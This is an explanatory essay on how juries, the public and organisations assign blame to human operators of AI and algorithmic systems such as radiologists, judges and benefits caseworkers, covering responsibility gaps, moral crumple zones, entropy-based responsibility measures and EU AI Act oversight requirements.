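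The yes-or-no question also limited participants to finding for or against the radiologist. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, let 199 US participants divide fault among a victim, the company that deployed a generative AI system, its user and the system itself, in cases such as a harmful weight-loss plan. About 36% gave some fault to the system. The researchers then explained that software isn't a legal person and can't be at fault in law, and asked for a new division. The system's share often moved to the user or the victim instead of going entirely to the company. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the system, depending on the method of calculation.

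The users in these cases were people prompting a chatbot or similar tool, not professionals at work. If the result also holds for professionals, a court that leaves software off the list of parties could increase the operator's share of the fault. A doctor sued over software that gave bad advice would have good reason to want the hospital and the developer in the case too.

### A judge and a drunk driver

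Legal scholars have had similar worries about judges. Harry Surden described a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score and faces an outcry when the defendant commits another crime. "The safer route for the judge is to simply adopt the automated recommendation," he wrote. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested whether the public actually assigns blame this way.

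Participants in the study read about a man convicted of repeat drunk driving. The judge gave him probation, and he later caused another drunk-driving crash that killed a pedestrian. The judge had decided alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Any advice was either for probation, meaning the judge had followed wrong advice, or for prison, meaning the judge had rejected right advice. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

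The first study pooled two representative US samples, with 923 and 1,842 people. Following the algorithm raised blame by 0.09 compared with deciding alone, although Surden's view implies that it should have reduced blame. Rejecting the algorithm raised blame by about 0.06. Both effects were small and didn't differ significantly from each other or from the effects of a probation officer's advice. A second study, with 1,423 people, found no significant difference in blame between judges who decided alone, followed the algorithm or rejected it.

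Participants blamed the algorithm when it wrongly recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports a comparable result from an experiment on generosity and selfishness. People who followed a human's advice seemed slightly less responsible than people who followed an AI's, but participants didn't punish them any less. Sharing responsibility with an adviser may do little to reduce the blame or punishment that the decision-maker faces.

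In the second judicial study, blame varied with participants' trust in experts, which the averages didn't show. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, participants with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least. When the judge followed it, they blamed the judge about 17% less, though this difference wasn't statistically clear. Surden's prediction may therefore hold for people who respect expert advice. Most of the sample didn't trust experts enough for a judge's rejection of the algorithm to increase their blame.

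Other participants seem to have thought that a judge who followed the algorithm was shirking. One wrote of judges that "they hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this belief accounts for about 66% of the effect of following the algorithm, but the effect wasn't significant in that sample, so the percentage means little. Perceived shirking is therefore only a reasonable guess about why following the algorithm didn't protect judges from blame.

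### Why courts and clinics might differ

The radiologist scored 23 points lower after rejecting correct advice than after sharing the software's mistake, while the judge scored no lower. One possible reason is that the bleed was visible on the scan, while nobody could have foreseen the drunk driver's next crash. This can't be the whole explanation, because choosing the right chemotherapy dose also required prediction, and doctors still gained from following the software.

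People may also want different things from the two professions. A doctor who ignores a test result looks careless, whereas a judge who relies on a score may seem to have handed a public duty to a machine. Shaffer and colleagues found that patients think less of doctors who use a computer, but that finding concerns whether the doctor consults one at all. Once the software has given its answer and the patient has been harmed, people seem to expect the doctor to have taken that answer seriously.

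The wording of the questions is probably at least as important. The malpractice studies asked about a duty of care, or whether a careful colleague could have made the same decision. Software that agreed with the doctor is a bit like a colleague who made the same decision, so its advice is directly relevant to the answer. Ozer and colleagues asked how much the judge was to blame, and a participant upset about a dead pedestrian can answer that without considering what other judges would have done. Researchers could test whether the difference comes from the professions or the questions by asking one group whether a reasonable judge could have granted probation, and another how much they blame the radiologist.

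The judicial experiments also covered only mistaken leniency. If a judge follows an algorithm and jails somebody harmless, nobody can observe the mistake, so the judge is unlikely to face any consequences.

### The incentive to defer

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a radiologist sees no bleed on 100 scans flagged by an AI and is wrong about five. If the radiologist rejects every flag, five patients are injured. If all five sued and juries decided as Bernstein's participants did, the radiologist would lose an average of 3.6 cases, compared with 2.8 without the AI. If the radiologist accepts every flag, there are no missed bleeds to sue over, but 95 patients needlessly have their treatment delayed or go through more tests, and few of them will learn that they had grounds for complaint.

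Accepting the flags might still be best for these patients, since a missed bleed can be catastrophic, but legal risk gives the radiologist a reason to accept them even when it isn't. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that disagreeing with AI is too risky for radiologists and that patients end up with anxiety and follow-up tests as a result.

Radiologists have more legal incentive to follow the software's flags than its all-clears. Bernstein's participants did not blame radiologists significantly less for missing a bleed when the software had missed it too, so a radiologist who suspects a bleed has no legal reason to accept an all-clear. Telling jurors the error rates would make it safer to reject a doubtful flag, but it would also make it safer to accept an all-clear, because only 34% of participants found a breach when they knew that the software's all-clears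 were nearly always right. A hospital that publishes its software's error rates to protect independent judgement could therefore also make its radiologists more relaxed about what the software misses.

In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 respondents (32%) worried about their legal position when they overrode the software. The survey can't show how many of them changed a reading because of this worry.

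The evidence about what judges do is better. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) gives a reason to think that Kentucky bail judges who were swayed by lenient recommendations were protecting themselves rather than learning something new about defendants. The judges already had the algorithm's predictions, so the recommendations should not have changed their decisions if all they did was provide information.

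Elections seem to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and soon returned to their usual behavior afterward. Defendants' misconduct before trial hardly changed. Some defendants were therefore probably detained because of the date of an election, with little benefit to public safety.

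These judges behaved as though the algorithm would protect them from blame, but Ozer and colleagues' participants gave them no such protection. The judges may be mistaken about the public. They may also be thinking of others, such as a rival candidate or a local newspaper, who could criticize them for ignoring a risk score far more harshly than the average voter would in a survey. Either way, operators respond to the blame they expect, so an agency can't assume that its staff will feel free to disagree with the software just because the public wouldn't mind.

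In 2024 the US Federation of State Medical Boards advised that physicians should be ready to explain why they followed or rejected an AI's recommendation, TechTarget reports. Sánchez describes a similar proposal that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected the advice, giving a reason beyond the fact that the system recommended it. If doctors had to write a sentence either way, disagreeing would no longer be the only choice that took extra work. A radiologist who had noted "no bleed on first reading" before the AI flagged the scan would also have evidence to show a jury, though radiologists in a hurry could start typing the same sentence every time.

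## Can the operator fairly be held responsible?

A radiologist who records a first reading can show that they examined the scan honestly, even if they missed a bleed. This counts in their favour because it seems unfair to blame people for harm they could not have foreseen or prevented. Juries and voters may blame operators anyway, so we need a standard for judging when that blame is fair.

### Control and knowledge

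Philosophers usually hold that moral responsibility requires knowledge and control. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias describes a responsible person as one who knows the particular facts surrounding an action and can freely choose it from a suitable set of alternatives.

An operator has control only if they can override the system, have the authority to do so, have enough time to decide, and have a better alternative to the system's output. They have enough knowledge if they knew, or could have found out with reasonable effort, that this particular output was probably wrong, even if they don't understand the software's code. Ignorance is no excuse when it results from carelessness, as when a caseworker deletes emails about the model's faults.

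A caseworker stopped a payment because a fraud model had matched the claimant to a stranger of the same name who had £30,000 in savings. The caseworker had the authority to let the payment through. But they had seven minutes for the file, and nothing in it contradicted the savings figure, so they had little chance of knowing that the model was wrong. If the savings record had shown a different date of birth, an attentive reader could have spotted the mistake, and blaming the caseworker would be much easier to justify.

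| | The operator could have noticed the error | The operator could not have noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator could change the result** | Blame is fair unless there is a good excuse | The operator should explain what they checked, but doesn't deserve blame |
| **The operator could not change it** | The operator should have warned someone who could | Any blame belongs elsewhere |

Most real cases fall between these categories, because control and knowledge are matters of degree. A tired caseworker with seven minutes might notice a wrong date of birth, but is less likely to than a rested colleague with half an hour.

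People can also be responsible for putting themselves in a position where they lack control. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but could have avoided drinking. Similarly, a doctor who skips the training for a diagnostic tool can't use the resulting ignorance as an excuse. Likewise, a manager who cuts the time for each file from 20 minutes to seven takes away much of the caseworkers' control, and should answer for the errors they no longer have time to catch.

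### The responsibility gap

Matthias thought that some machines would cause harm for which nobody meets these conditions. He was writing about machines that keep learning while in use, such as a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. If the lift strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, the manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias called it a "responsibility gap" when nobody can be held responsible for such harm.

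Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. He imagined an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, and asked whom we should try for the war crime. The two arguments differ in detail, but we can combine them as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a harm only if they had enough control and knowledge.
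2. The person operating a learning machine doesn't have enough of either.
3. The people who built the machine and put it to use don't either, and the machine itself can't be responsible.
4. Somebody ought to be responsible for the harm.
5. Some harms are therefore ones for which somebody ought to be responsible but nobody is.

The opening premise is plausible for blame but not for every kind of responsibility. Matthias discusses moral and legal responsibility together, including liability. But as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), some forms of legal liability require only fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention and opportunity. A court could therefore make an agency pay for a wrongly stopped benefit without finding anybody to blame, so any responsibility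 gap mainly concerns blame.

Matthias supports the premise about operators by arguing that nobody can supervise a machine that has more information than they do or works too fast to follow. He considers having an expert verify every diagnosis made by a cancer-detection program, but rejects the idea because the program was meant for places with no expert. He adds that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. But hospitals with plenty of radiologists still buy software because it saves time or finds cancers that a tired radiologist misses. Sparrow's example of a fighter pilot is closer to a modern operator's position. The pilot makes the final decision to fire but relies on a computer to tell friend from foe. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the computer is wrong.

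One answer is that operators are responsible for choosing to rely on the machine, even if they can't control what it does. Matthias himself says that by operating a machine as its manufacturer specifies, people signal that they accept responsibility for the consequences. For example, a family doctor who buys a skin-cancer app knowing that it misses one melanoma in ten can't disclaim responsibility for a melanoma it misses, because the doctor could have referred doubtful cases to a specialist.

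This works well for the doctor, who chose the app, but badly for a caseworker whose agency installed the fraud model. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, note that the employees who use such systems usually have no say in whether to introduce them. A caseworker can still choose how much weight to give a flag, and should answer for that choice. But somebody else decided to rely on the model and is responsible for that decision.

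The next candidates are the developers and deployers. Matthias argues that programmers lose control as machines learn from their surroundings, and that machines which learn by trial and error are bound to make mistakes. Sparrow adds that manufacturers who disclose a weapon's limitations pass the responsibility to whoever sends it into battle. But once the weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks the commanding officer is no longer comparable to one who fires long-range artillery and accepts that some shells will miss, because the officer would be answering for decisions they didn't control. The machine can't be held responsible instead, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and only something that can suffer can be punished.

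The artillery comparison seems to suit benefits better than Sparrow's imagined aircraft. Suppose an agency's tests show that a fraud model will wrongly flag about 30 of every 1,000 claimants. The agency can't predict which 30, but it knows enough to decide whether the model is worth using and to set up a fast way to restore their payments. Matthias argues that such statistics don't help assign responsibility because they don't guarantee against errors. He is right that they don't make anyone to blame for a particular error, but an agency that knows the error rate and still uses the model is answerable for accepting that rate, just as a drug regulator is answerable for approving a medicine that harms a few of the people who take it.

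Much of the software used on claimants and defendants is also simpler than Matthias's lifts. Anyone with the formula for the Public Safety Assessment, the bail tool from the Dane County trial, can check a defendant's score. Matthias accepts that people can inspect and correct programs made of explicit rules.

An organisation may also be responsible when none of its members knew enough to prevent the harm. In the case of the namesake's savings, the developer knew how the software matched names, the manager knew that nobody had run the final test, and the caseworker saw the claimant's file. Had they shared what they knew, they would probably have caught the error. Adensamer and colleagues call it a "responsibility vacuum" when an organisation has neglected to settle who is responsible for what. A vacuum can look like a gap from outside, because the claimant is sent from one office to another.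 But the organisation could have prevented it by assigning the work properly.

A benefits agency can explain its decisions, pay compensation and change its rules, and its managers can lose their jobs. Those are most of the things a wronged claimant could want. A sceptic could still object that organisations fail Sparrow's test, because an agency can't suffer any more than a drone can. If the claimant also wants someone to feel guilty, only a person can do that, and there may not always be a person who deserves to feel guilty.

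The easiest premise to doubt is that somebody ought to be responsible. Matthias describes a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. He says nobody is at fault and society bears the loss. A few unforeseeable software errors could perhaps be treated the same way. Sparrow also accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. He thinks we owe it to the people we kill, and to their families, to have someone answer for the deaths.

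Claimants are owed something similar, though with less at stake. After a single freak error, a correction and an apology are enough, and nobody has to be blamed. If the same error keeps happening and nobody has the job of fixing it, calling each case an accident becomes an excuse. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for preventing further errors, even when nobody deserves blame for those that have occurred.

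In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does. They call this "blank check" responsibility. A minister who did this for a fraud model could promise to explain its errors and resign if they were bad enough, which would give the minister a strong reason to have the model tested. The proposal is better at settling who must answer for an error than who is to blame for it, because a promise can't make the minister guilty of an error that the minister couldn't have known about.

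These objections leave room for only a small responsibility gap. It requires a harm that the operator couldn't have noticed, that the developer and deployer couldn't have expected even as a statistical risk, and that still warrants blaming someone. Most wrongly stopped payments won't fit this description.

### Designing control in

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that some systems would leave nobody in control, and ask how to build ones that don't. Their theory of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, sets two conditions that a system has to meet.

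The condition they call "tracking" requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. For example, a benefits agency may want to stop payments to people who are hiding savings. If a model stops someone's payment because of savings that belong to a stranger, it isn't responding to the agency's reason or to the relevant fact of who owns the money. The model fails this condition regardless of how many caseworkers sign its output.

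The "tracing" condition requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person need not be the operator. If a caseworker can't tell that the model confuses people with the same name, the agency could still meet the condition by having an analyst who understands the matching rule, has the power to suspend it, and accepts responsibility for its errors.

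A human in the loop isn't enough to meet either condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven repeat the example of a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. This person causes the result but doesn't have enough information or options to control it. Other operators may have enough information and options but not understand what the system can really do.

Under this approach, the responsibility gap looks more like a consequence of choices than a fact about machines. Matthias thought that society couldn't do without learning machines, so it would have to live with the gap or find a new way to assign responsibility. A 90-storey tower may need a learning lift system, but agencies assessed benefit claims for decades without fraud scores. If an agency could use a system that someone can answer for, it is responsible for choosing one that nobody can.

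The weakness of the tracing condition is that an organisation could satisfy it on paper just by entering a name beside each system in a register. The easiest name to enter is that of the caseworker who signs the decision.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which a human operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

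One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Early the next morning, over the Atlantic, ice blocked the tubes that measured the plane's airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot switched itself off. Two co-pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, while the captain was on a rest break. The plane had also lost the automatic protection that normally keeps that type of plane from stalling.

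One co-pilot pulled the nose up. The plane climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded, but it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer treated the reading as invalid. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The crew never recovered from the stall. The plane hit the ocean less than five minutes after the autopilot had switched off, killing everyone on board.

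The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish points out that automation also played a part. It had done most of the flying for years, which left pilots little practice at flying by hand. It then returned control to them in an emergency, with confusing information. French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Other crews had reported ice in the same kind of tube before the accident. The airline and the manufacturer were therefore better placed than the co-pilots to foresee the danger.

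A responsibility gap exists when nobody meets the conditions for blame, whereas in a moral crumple zone somebody does, but the blame falls on a person who meets them less well. We can usually tell the two apart by asking who else knew about the danger and could have acted on it. In the case of the namesake's savings, the developer who wrote a careless rule and the manager who skipped the test both fit that description, so there is no gap, and disciplining only the caseworker would make the caseworker a crumple zone.

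The remedies differ too. If nobody is to blame, society can compensate the victim and share the cost, or stop using the machine. But compensating the victim does not by itself correct the injustice to an operator who is wrongly blamed. Talk of a gap can even help create a crumple zone, because a developer who persuades everyone that no engineer could have foreseen the error leaves the operator as the only person still under suspicion.

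It is uncertain how often operators become crumple zones. In the driving experiments by Awad and colleagues, people didn't clearly blame a human more for sharing control with a machine, though they blamed the machine less. Elish's cases show that this happens, but they are a few well-known accidents and can't show how common it is among caseworkers, whose mistakes rarely make the news.

### Measuring the operator's share

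Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, distinguish the duties that an organisation assigns to an operator from the operator's causal responsibility, or actual effect on outcomes. The two can differ even when the operator has full authority to override the system. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), they quantify causal responsibility using entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory.

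The entropy of an outcome Z, written H(Z), depends on the probability p of each possible result:

H(Z) = −Σ p × log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, because there is nothing to be uncertain about. If Y is the system's output, H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know what the system said. The operator's share is:

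responsibility = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The operator's share of responsibility is 0 if we can predict the decision exactly from the system's output, and 1 if the output doesn't help us predict it at all.

Imagine a caseworker who receives equal numbers of "pay" and "refuse" recommendations and departs from them at random in 5% of cases. The final decisions are then also split equally, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Given the recommendation, there is a 95% chance that the caseworker follows it and a 5% chance of the opposite decision:

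H(Z|Y) = −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29

The caseworker's share is therefore 29%. The same calculation gives these figures for other rates:

| How often the caseworker departs from the advice | Caseworker's share |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 20% | 72% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 100% | 0% |

The measure captures how independent a caseworker's decisions are of the system, not how good they are, as the last two rows show. A caseworker who ignores the system and flips a coin departs from its advice half the time and scores 100%. One who always does the opposite of what the system advises scores 0%, because its output still determines the decision.

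This measure can also give a careful operator too little credit, because it counts only what the human adds to the system's answer. A radiologist who reads every scan unaided and reaches the same answer as an accurate program 99% of the time could have the same 8% share as one who approves every output but clicks the wrong button once in 100 scans. Yet the first radiologist's patients would be far safer if the program failed.

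The share also depends on how common each recommendation is. If only 10% of recommendations were for refusal, a caseworker who departed from the recommendation at random in 5% of cases would have a share of about 49% rather than 29%. An agency therefore couldn't set one minimum score for all its offices.

Douer and Meyer also warn that the measure is an average over many cases, so it can't settle who was responsible for a particular event. A caseworker with a share of 8% may have fully controlled the one decision that harmed a claimant, for instance by overriding a correct recommendation to pay. Courts shouldn't use the score to divide damages, but it is useful as a warning to whoever designs the job. A score close to zero means that, regardless of the operator's job description, the final decisions would have been almost the same without the operator.

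### How responsible operators feel

A later study, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), tested whether people know how much they contribute. It asked 60 students to act as quality inspectors who accept or reject items by the length of a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. For half the students they overlapped a lot, which made the task hard to do unaided. Every student worked with two automatic classifiers, one right 69% of the time and the other 87%.

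The researchers calculated the share a perfectly rational inspector would have, measured the share students actually had, and asked the students to rate their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's task | Classifier | Ideal share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 69% accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | 87% accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier | 69% accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
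| Easier | 87% accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Students with the hard task and the good classifier interfered far too much. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the classifier every time. A second experiment with 30 students found nearly the same result for this combination, a measured share of 43% against an ideal of 12%.

The students' average ratings of their own contribution rose and fell with their measured share, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six conditions in the two experiments. Six averages can hide a lot of disagreement between individuals, so this doesn't show that each student judged their own share accurately. The ratings also depended more on how good the classifier seemed than on what the students had actually contributed. An operator who overestimates a system could therefore feel that they contribute little while still making decisions that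 matter.

The three questions behind these ratings covered how much students had used the classifier and whether they could have done as well without it, not whether they would feel guilty about a mistake. A separate item measured agreement that a human aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, agreement averaged 5.9 out of 7 for the weaker classifier and between 4.3 and 5.0 for the better one. Even where people thought the human contributed little, they still leaned towards saying the human was responsible.

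Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked about moral responsibility directly in *Don't blame me*. In their experiment, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten short videos in which the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather, and had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI greyed out the ones it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one.

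Participants with one selectable action felt less morally responsible for a crash than those in each of the other groups, and the effect was large (eta-squared of about 0.36). They also thought they had less knowledge and less causal influence. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between participants with two, four and six actions. Ratings of the developer's responsibility stayed about the same in every group, so participants with no choice didn't simply transfer their own share to the developer.

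The participants with one action also made the most accurate decisions. The experiment's design more or less guaranteed this, because the simulated AI always left the right action available in the nine flights that counted towards accuracy, so these participants could go wrong only by not choosing it. A real system sometimes removes the right action, and an operator with one button can't restore it. More surprisingly, participants with two actions kept their sense of responsibility but weren't significantly more accurate than those with six, even though the AI had removed most of the wrong actions.

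A company that runs drones therefore seems to face a trade-off. If the AI is very reliable, leaving the operator only one option prevents crashes, but the operator then does little more than watch. Giving the operator a real choice keeps them responsible but lets some bad decisions through. Which is better depends on why the operator is there. If the operator is there only to avoid crashes and the AI is nearly always right, the company might do better to remove the operator and accept the responsibility itself. If the operator is there to catch the AI's mistakes, they cannot do so with only one option.

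Faas and colleagues suggest that designers can limit an operator's choices without reducing felt responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn that designers may be tempted to offer sham choices. Their experiment makes this danger look greater than they suggest. In the tenth flight, every available action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience one before answering the questionnaire. People with six options had no more power to prevent that crash than people with one, but they felt more responsible, apparently because they seemed to have a choice.

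A benefits agency could exploit this without meaning to. Its screen might let a caseworker choose only between "stop payment" and "stop payment pending review". The caseworker would probably feel responsible for the decision, but the claimant would miss the rent either way. A choice can fairly be called real only if at least one option would have spared the claimant if the system was wrong, and the caseworker had some way of knowing when to pick it.

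Participants also monitored a simulated drone after brief instructions and a practice trial, and their decisions had no real-world consequences. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong dose on a system's advice may feel terrible even if the screen offered only one option.

### What the deployer owes the operator

Responsibility can make people more careful. Adensamer and colleagues cite research in which people who felt accountable for their decisions examined them more thoroughly and were less prone to automation bias. So rather than stop holding operators responsible, which might seem kindest, it is better to expect them to answer for their work and make sure they can do it properly.

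The central principle, as Adensamer and colleagues put it, is that "responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making." A deployer can apply it by giving operators more control or by holding them responsible for less. If caseworkers have more files than they can properly review, the agency can hire more caseworkers, send them fewer files, or admit that nobody checked some decisions and take responsibility for those itself.

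To help organisations find such mismatches before introducing a system, Adensamer and colleagues worked with the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, to develop a questionnaire-based tool called VERA. Users enter who performs each task, who has to solve problems and bear the consequences, who has authority to make changes, and who can complain to whom. The tool flags possible problems, such as a task assigned to nobody, or an evaluator who also manages the data and so would be checking their own work.

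In the case of the namesake's savings, an agency might record that the caseworker is responsible for wrongly stopped payments but only a central data team can correct the records. VERA would flag that the person responsible can't fix the cause. The agency could then let caseworkers suspend a disputed record, or hold the data team responsible for it. VERA can't check whether the answers are true, so a manager could enter a complaints channel that nobody reads. The pandemic prevented its developers from testing it in case studies, so its usefulness in a real agency is unproven.

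The deployer should also tell operators what it knows about the system's errors. An agency that knows its model confuses people with the same name, but doesn't tell its caseworkers, cannot fairly blame them for missing the next such error. This duty continues after the system is in use, because errors are often discovered through appeals that the original caseworker never hears about.

Operators also need a safe way to refuse the role. A caseworker who realises that a review is a formality can sign anyway, which helps to deceive claimants, or object and risk being the slowest person in the office. It would be unfair to expect caseworkers to take that risk. But if an agency let them mark a file "not reviewed" without penalty, it could fairly expect their signature on any other file to mean that they had reviewed it.

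When a claimant is harmed, the agency can judge the caseworker by how they used the time, information and authority they had, including whether they opened the file and compared the dates of birth. If the caseworker did both and still missed the error, the agency owes them a public statement that the software was at fault.

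## What competence operators would need

Judging a caseworker by how they handled a file requires some idea of what a competent one would have done. In medicine, patients want doctors' competence to come from formal training in how AI goes wrong.

### What patients ask for

Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, surveyed 524 US adults in November 2025. When asked how important it was for their trust to know that a doctor had formal training in the limitations and potential errors of AI, 93.9% of respondents said it was essential (59.4%) or very important (34.5%). In the same survey, 81.1% were very or extremely concerned that future doctors might rely too much on AI.

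These figures probably overstate the demand. The participants were a convenience sample from a commercial online panel. About 65% were men, only 4% were under 30, and over a third had household incomes of at least $150,000. The question about overreliance described doctors who rely "too much" on AI "without critically questioning" its results, and almost anyone would say they object to that. All 524 participants answered a question about how their doctor had reacted when they brought up AI information on their symptoms, and only 9% chose "none of the answers". The other 91% probably had not all had such a conversation, so some may have answered without much thought.

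Participants also seemed to want two kinds of training that would compete for teaching time. About 85% thought medical schools should require training on the use, ethics and limitations of AI. But when asked to assume that AI would reliably handle technical tasks, 70% wanted medical schools to focus on empathy, communication and ethical judgement, while 30% wanted them to focus on clinical skills such as physical examination. The majority's preference is sensible if the AI is reliable, but if it isn't, doctors will need those clinical skills to notice its mistakes.

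### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has three articles on the competence of people who work with AI. Article 26(2) requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

Article 14 is mainly about developers. They must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

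- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and spot malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Article 4, which covers AI systems generally, originally required developers and deployers to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, weakened this duty, explaining that strict obligations didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms. Organisations now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they needn't guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

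The amendment postponed Articles 14 and 26(2) without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also exempts high-risk systems already in use by those dates, unless their design changes significantly. Even exempt systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities. A benefits agency that installs a high-risk system in mid-2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore run it for three years before Article 26(2) requires the agency to assign competent people to oversee it.

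European guidance on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, says that human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". A caseworker could pass the UK test by reading every file carefully, even if they were very poor at spotting the system's errors.

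None of these rules defines competence. "Necessary competence" is circular, because it means whatever competence the job needs. Article 14 deals with knowledge of the system but doesn't mention knowledge of medicine or benefits law. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that Article 14 covers the system's output but not its input. A caseworker could understand a fraud score perfectly without knowing that the savings figure behind it came from matching names.

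A law on operator competence has to be somewhat vague, because a person watching automated passport barriers and a radiologist looking for cancer need different skills. But it can leave the required level of competence open and still specify how to check whether an operator has reached it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this effectively only if four conditions hold.

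| Condition | What it means | How a caseworker might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | They can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | A manager routinely reverses their overrides |
| Epistemic access | They know enough about the situation, including what would avert the harm | Nothing on the screen shows that the savings belong to a namesake |
| Self-control | They can decide on an action and carry it out | By the 58th file of the day, they can't keep their mind on the work |
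| Fitting intentions | They want to do the job properly | Their bonus depends on how many payments they stop |

Sterz and colleagues leave competence off their list of conditions because they think of it as knowing how to do a task and being able to do it. Competence therefore helps bring about those conditions but isn't one itself. This distinction is useful because training can improve a caseworker's knowledge but can't stop a manager from reversing the caseworker's decisions.

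Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility. On their account, any operator who is an effective safeguard could also fairly be blamed for failing. An agency therefore can't get good oversight from caseworkers it has left without the knowledge or power to be responsible.

The fourth condition is the hardest to regulate, and it has little equivalent in the AI Act. An agency can't inspect a caseworker's motives, but it can look for conflicts between the caseworker's duties. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who has to invite only the best candidates and also correct the system's unfairness. If correcting it means inviting people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason not to look for unfairness. Making someone else responsible for correcting unfairness would remove that reason.

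The conditions come in degrees, but Sterz and colleagues don't say how much of each is enough. Because they focus on reducing risk, they also pay less attention to operators who change correct results to wrong ones, which can do as much harm as missing errors. To be useful to an agency, the conditions have to become requirements it can test.

### Expertise in the subject and in the tool

Operators need domain expertise because without it they have nothing to compare the system's output with. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built the radiologists' confidence. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

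| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced groups differed in accuracy by less than three percentage points when the suggestions were right, but by about 26 points when they were wrong. A hospital that observes its radiologists only while the software is working well may therefore not be able to tell the experts from the novices.

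Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion, so expertise is far from a complete defence. The suggestions were wrong much more often than those of a tool a hospital would buy, but people tend to check a system less when it has been reliable, so they may be less likely to catch such a tool's errors.

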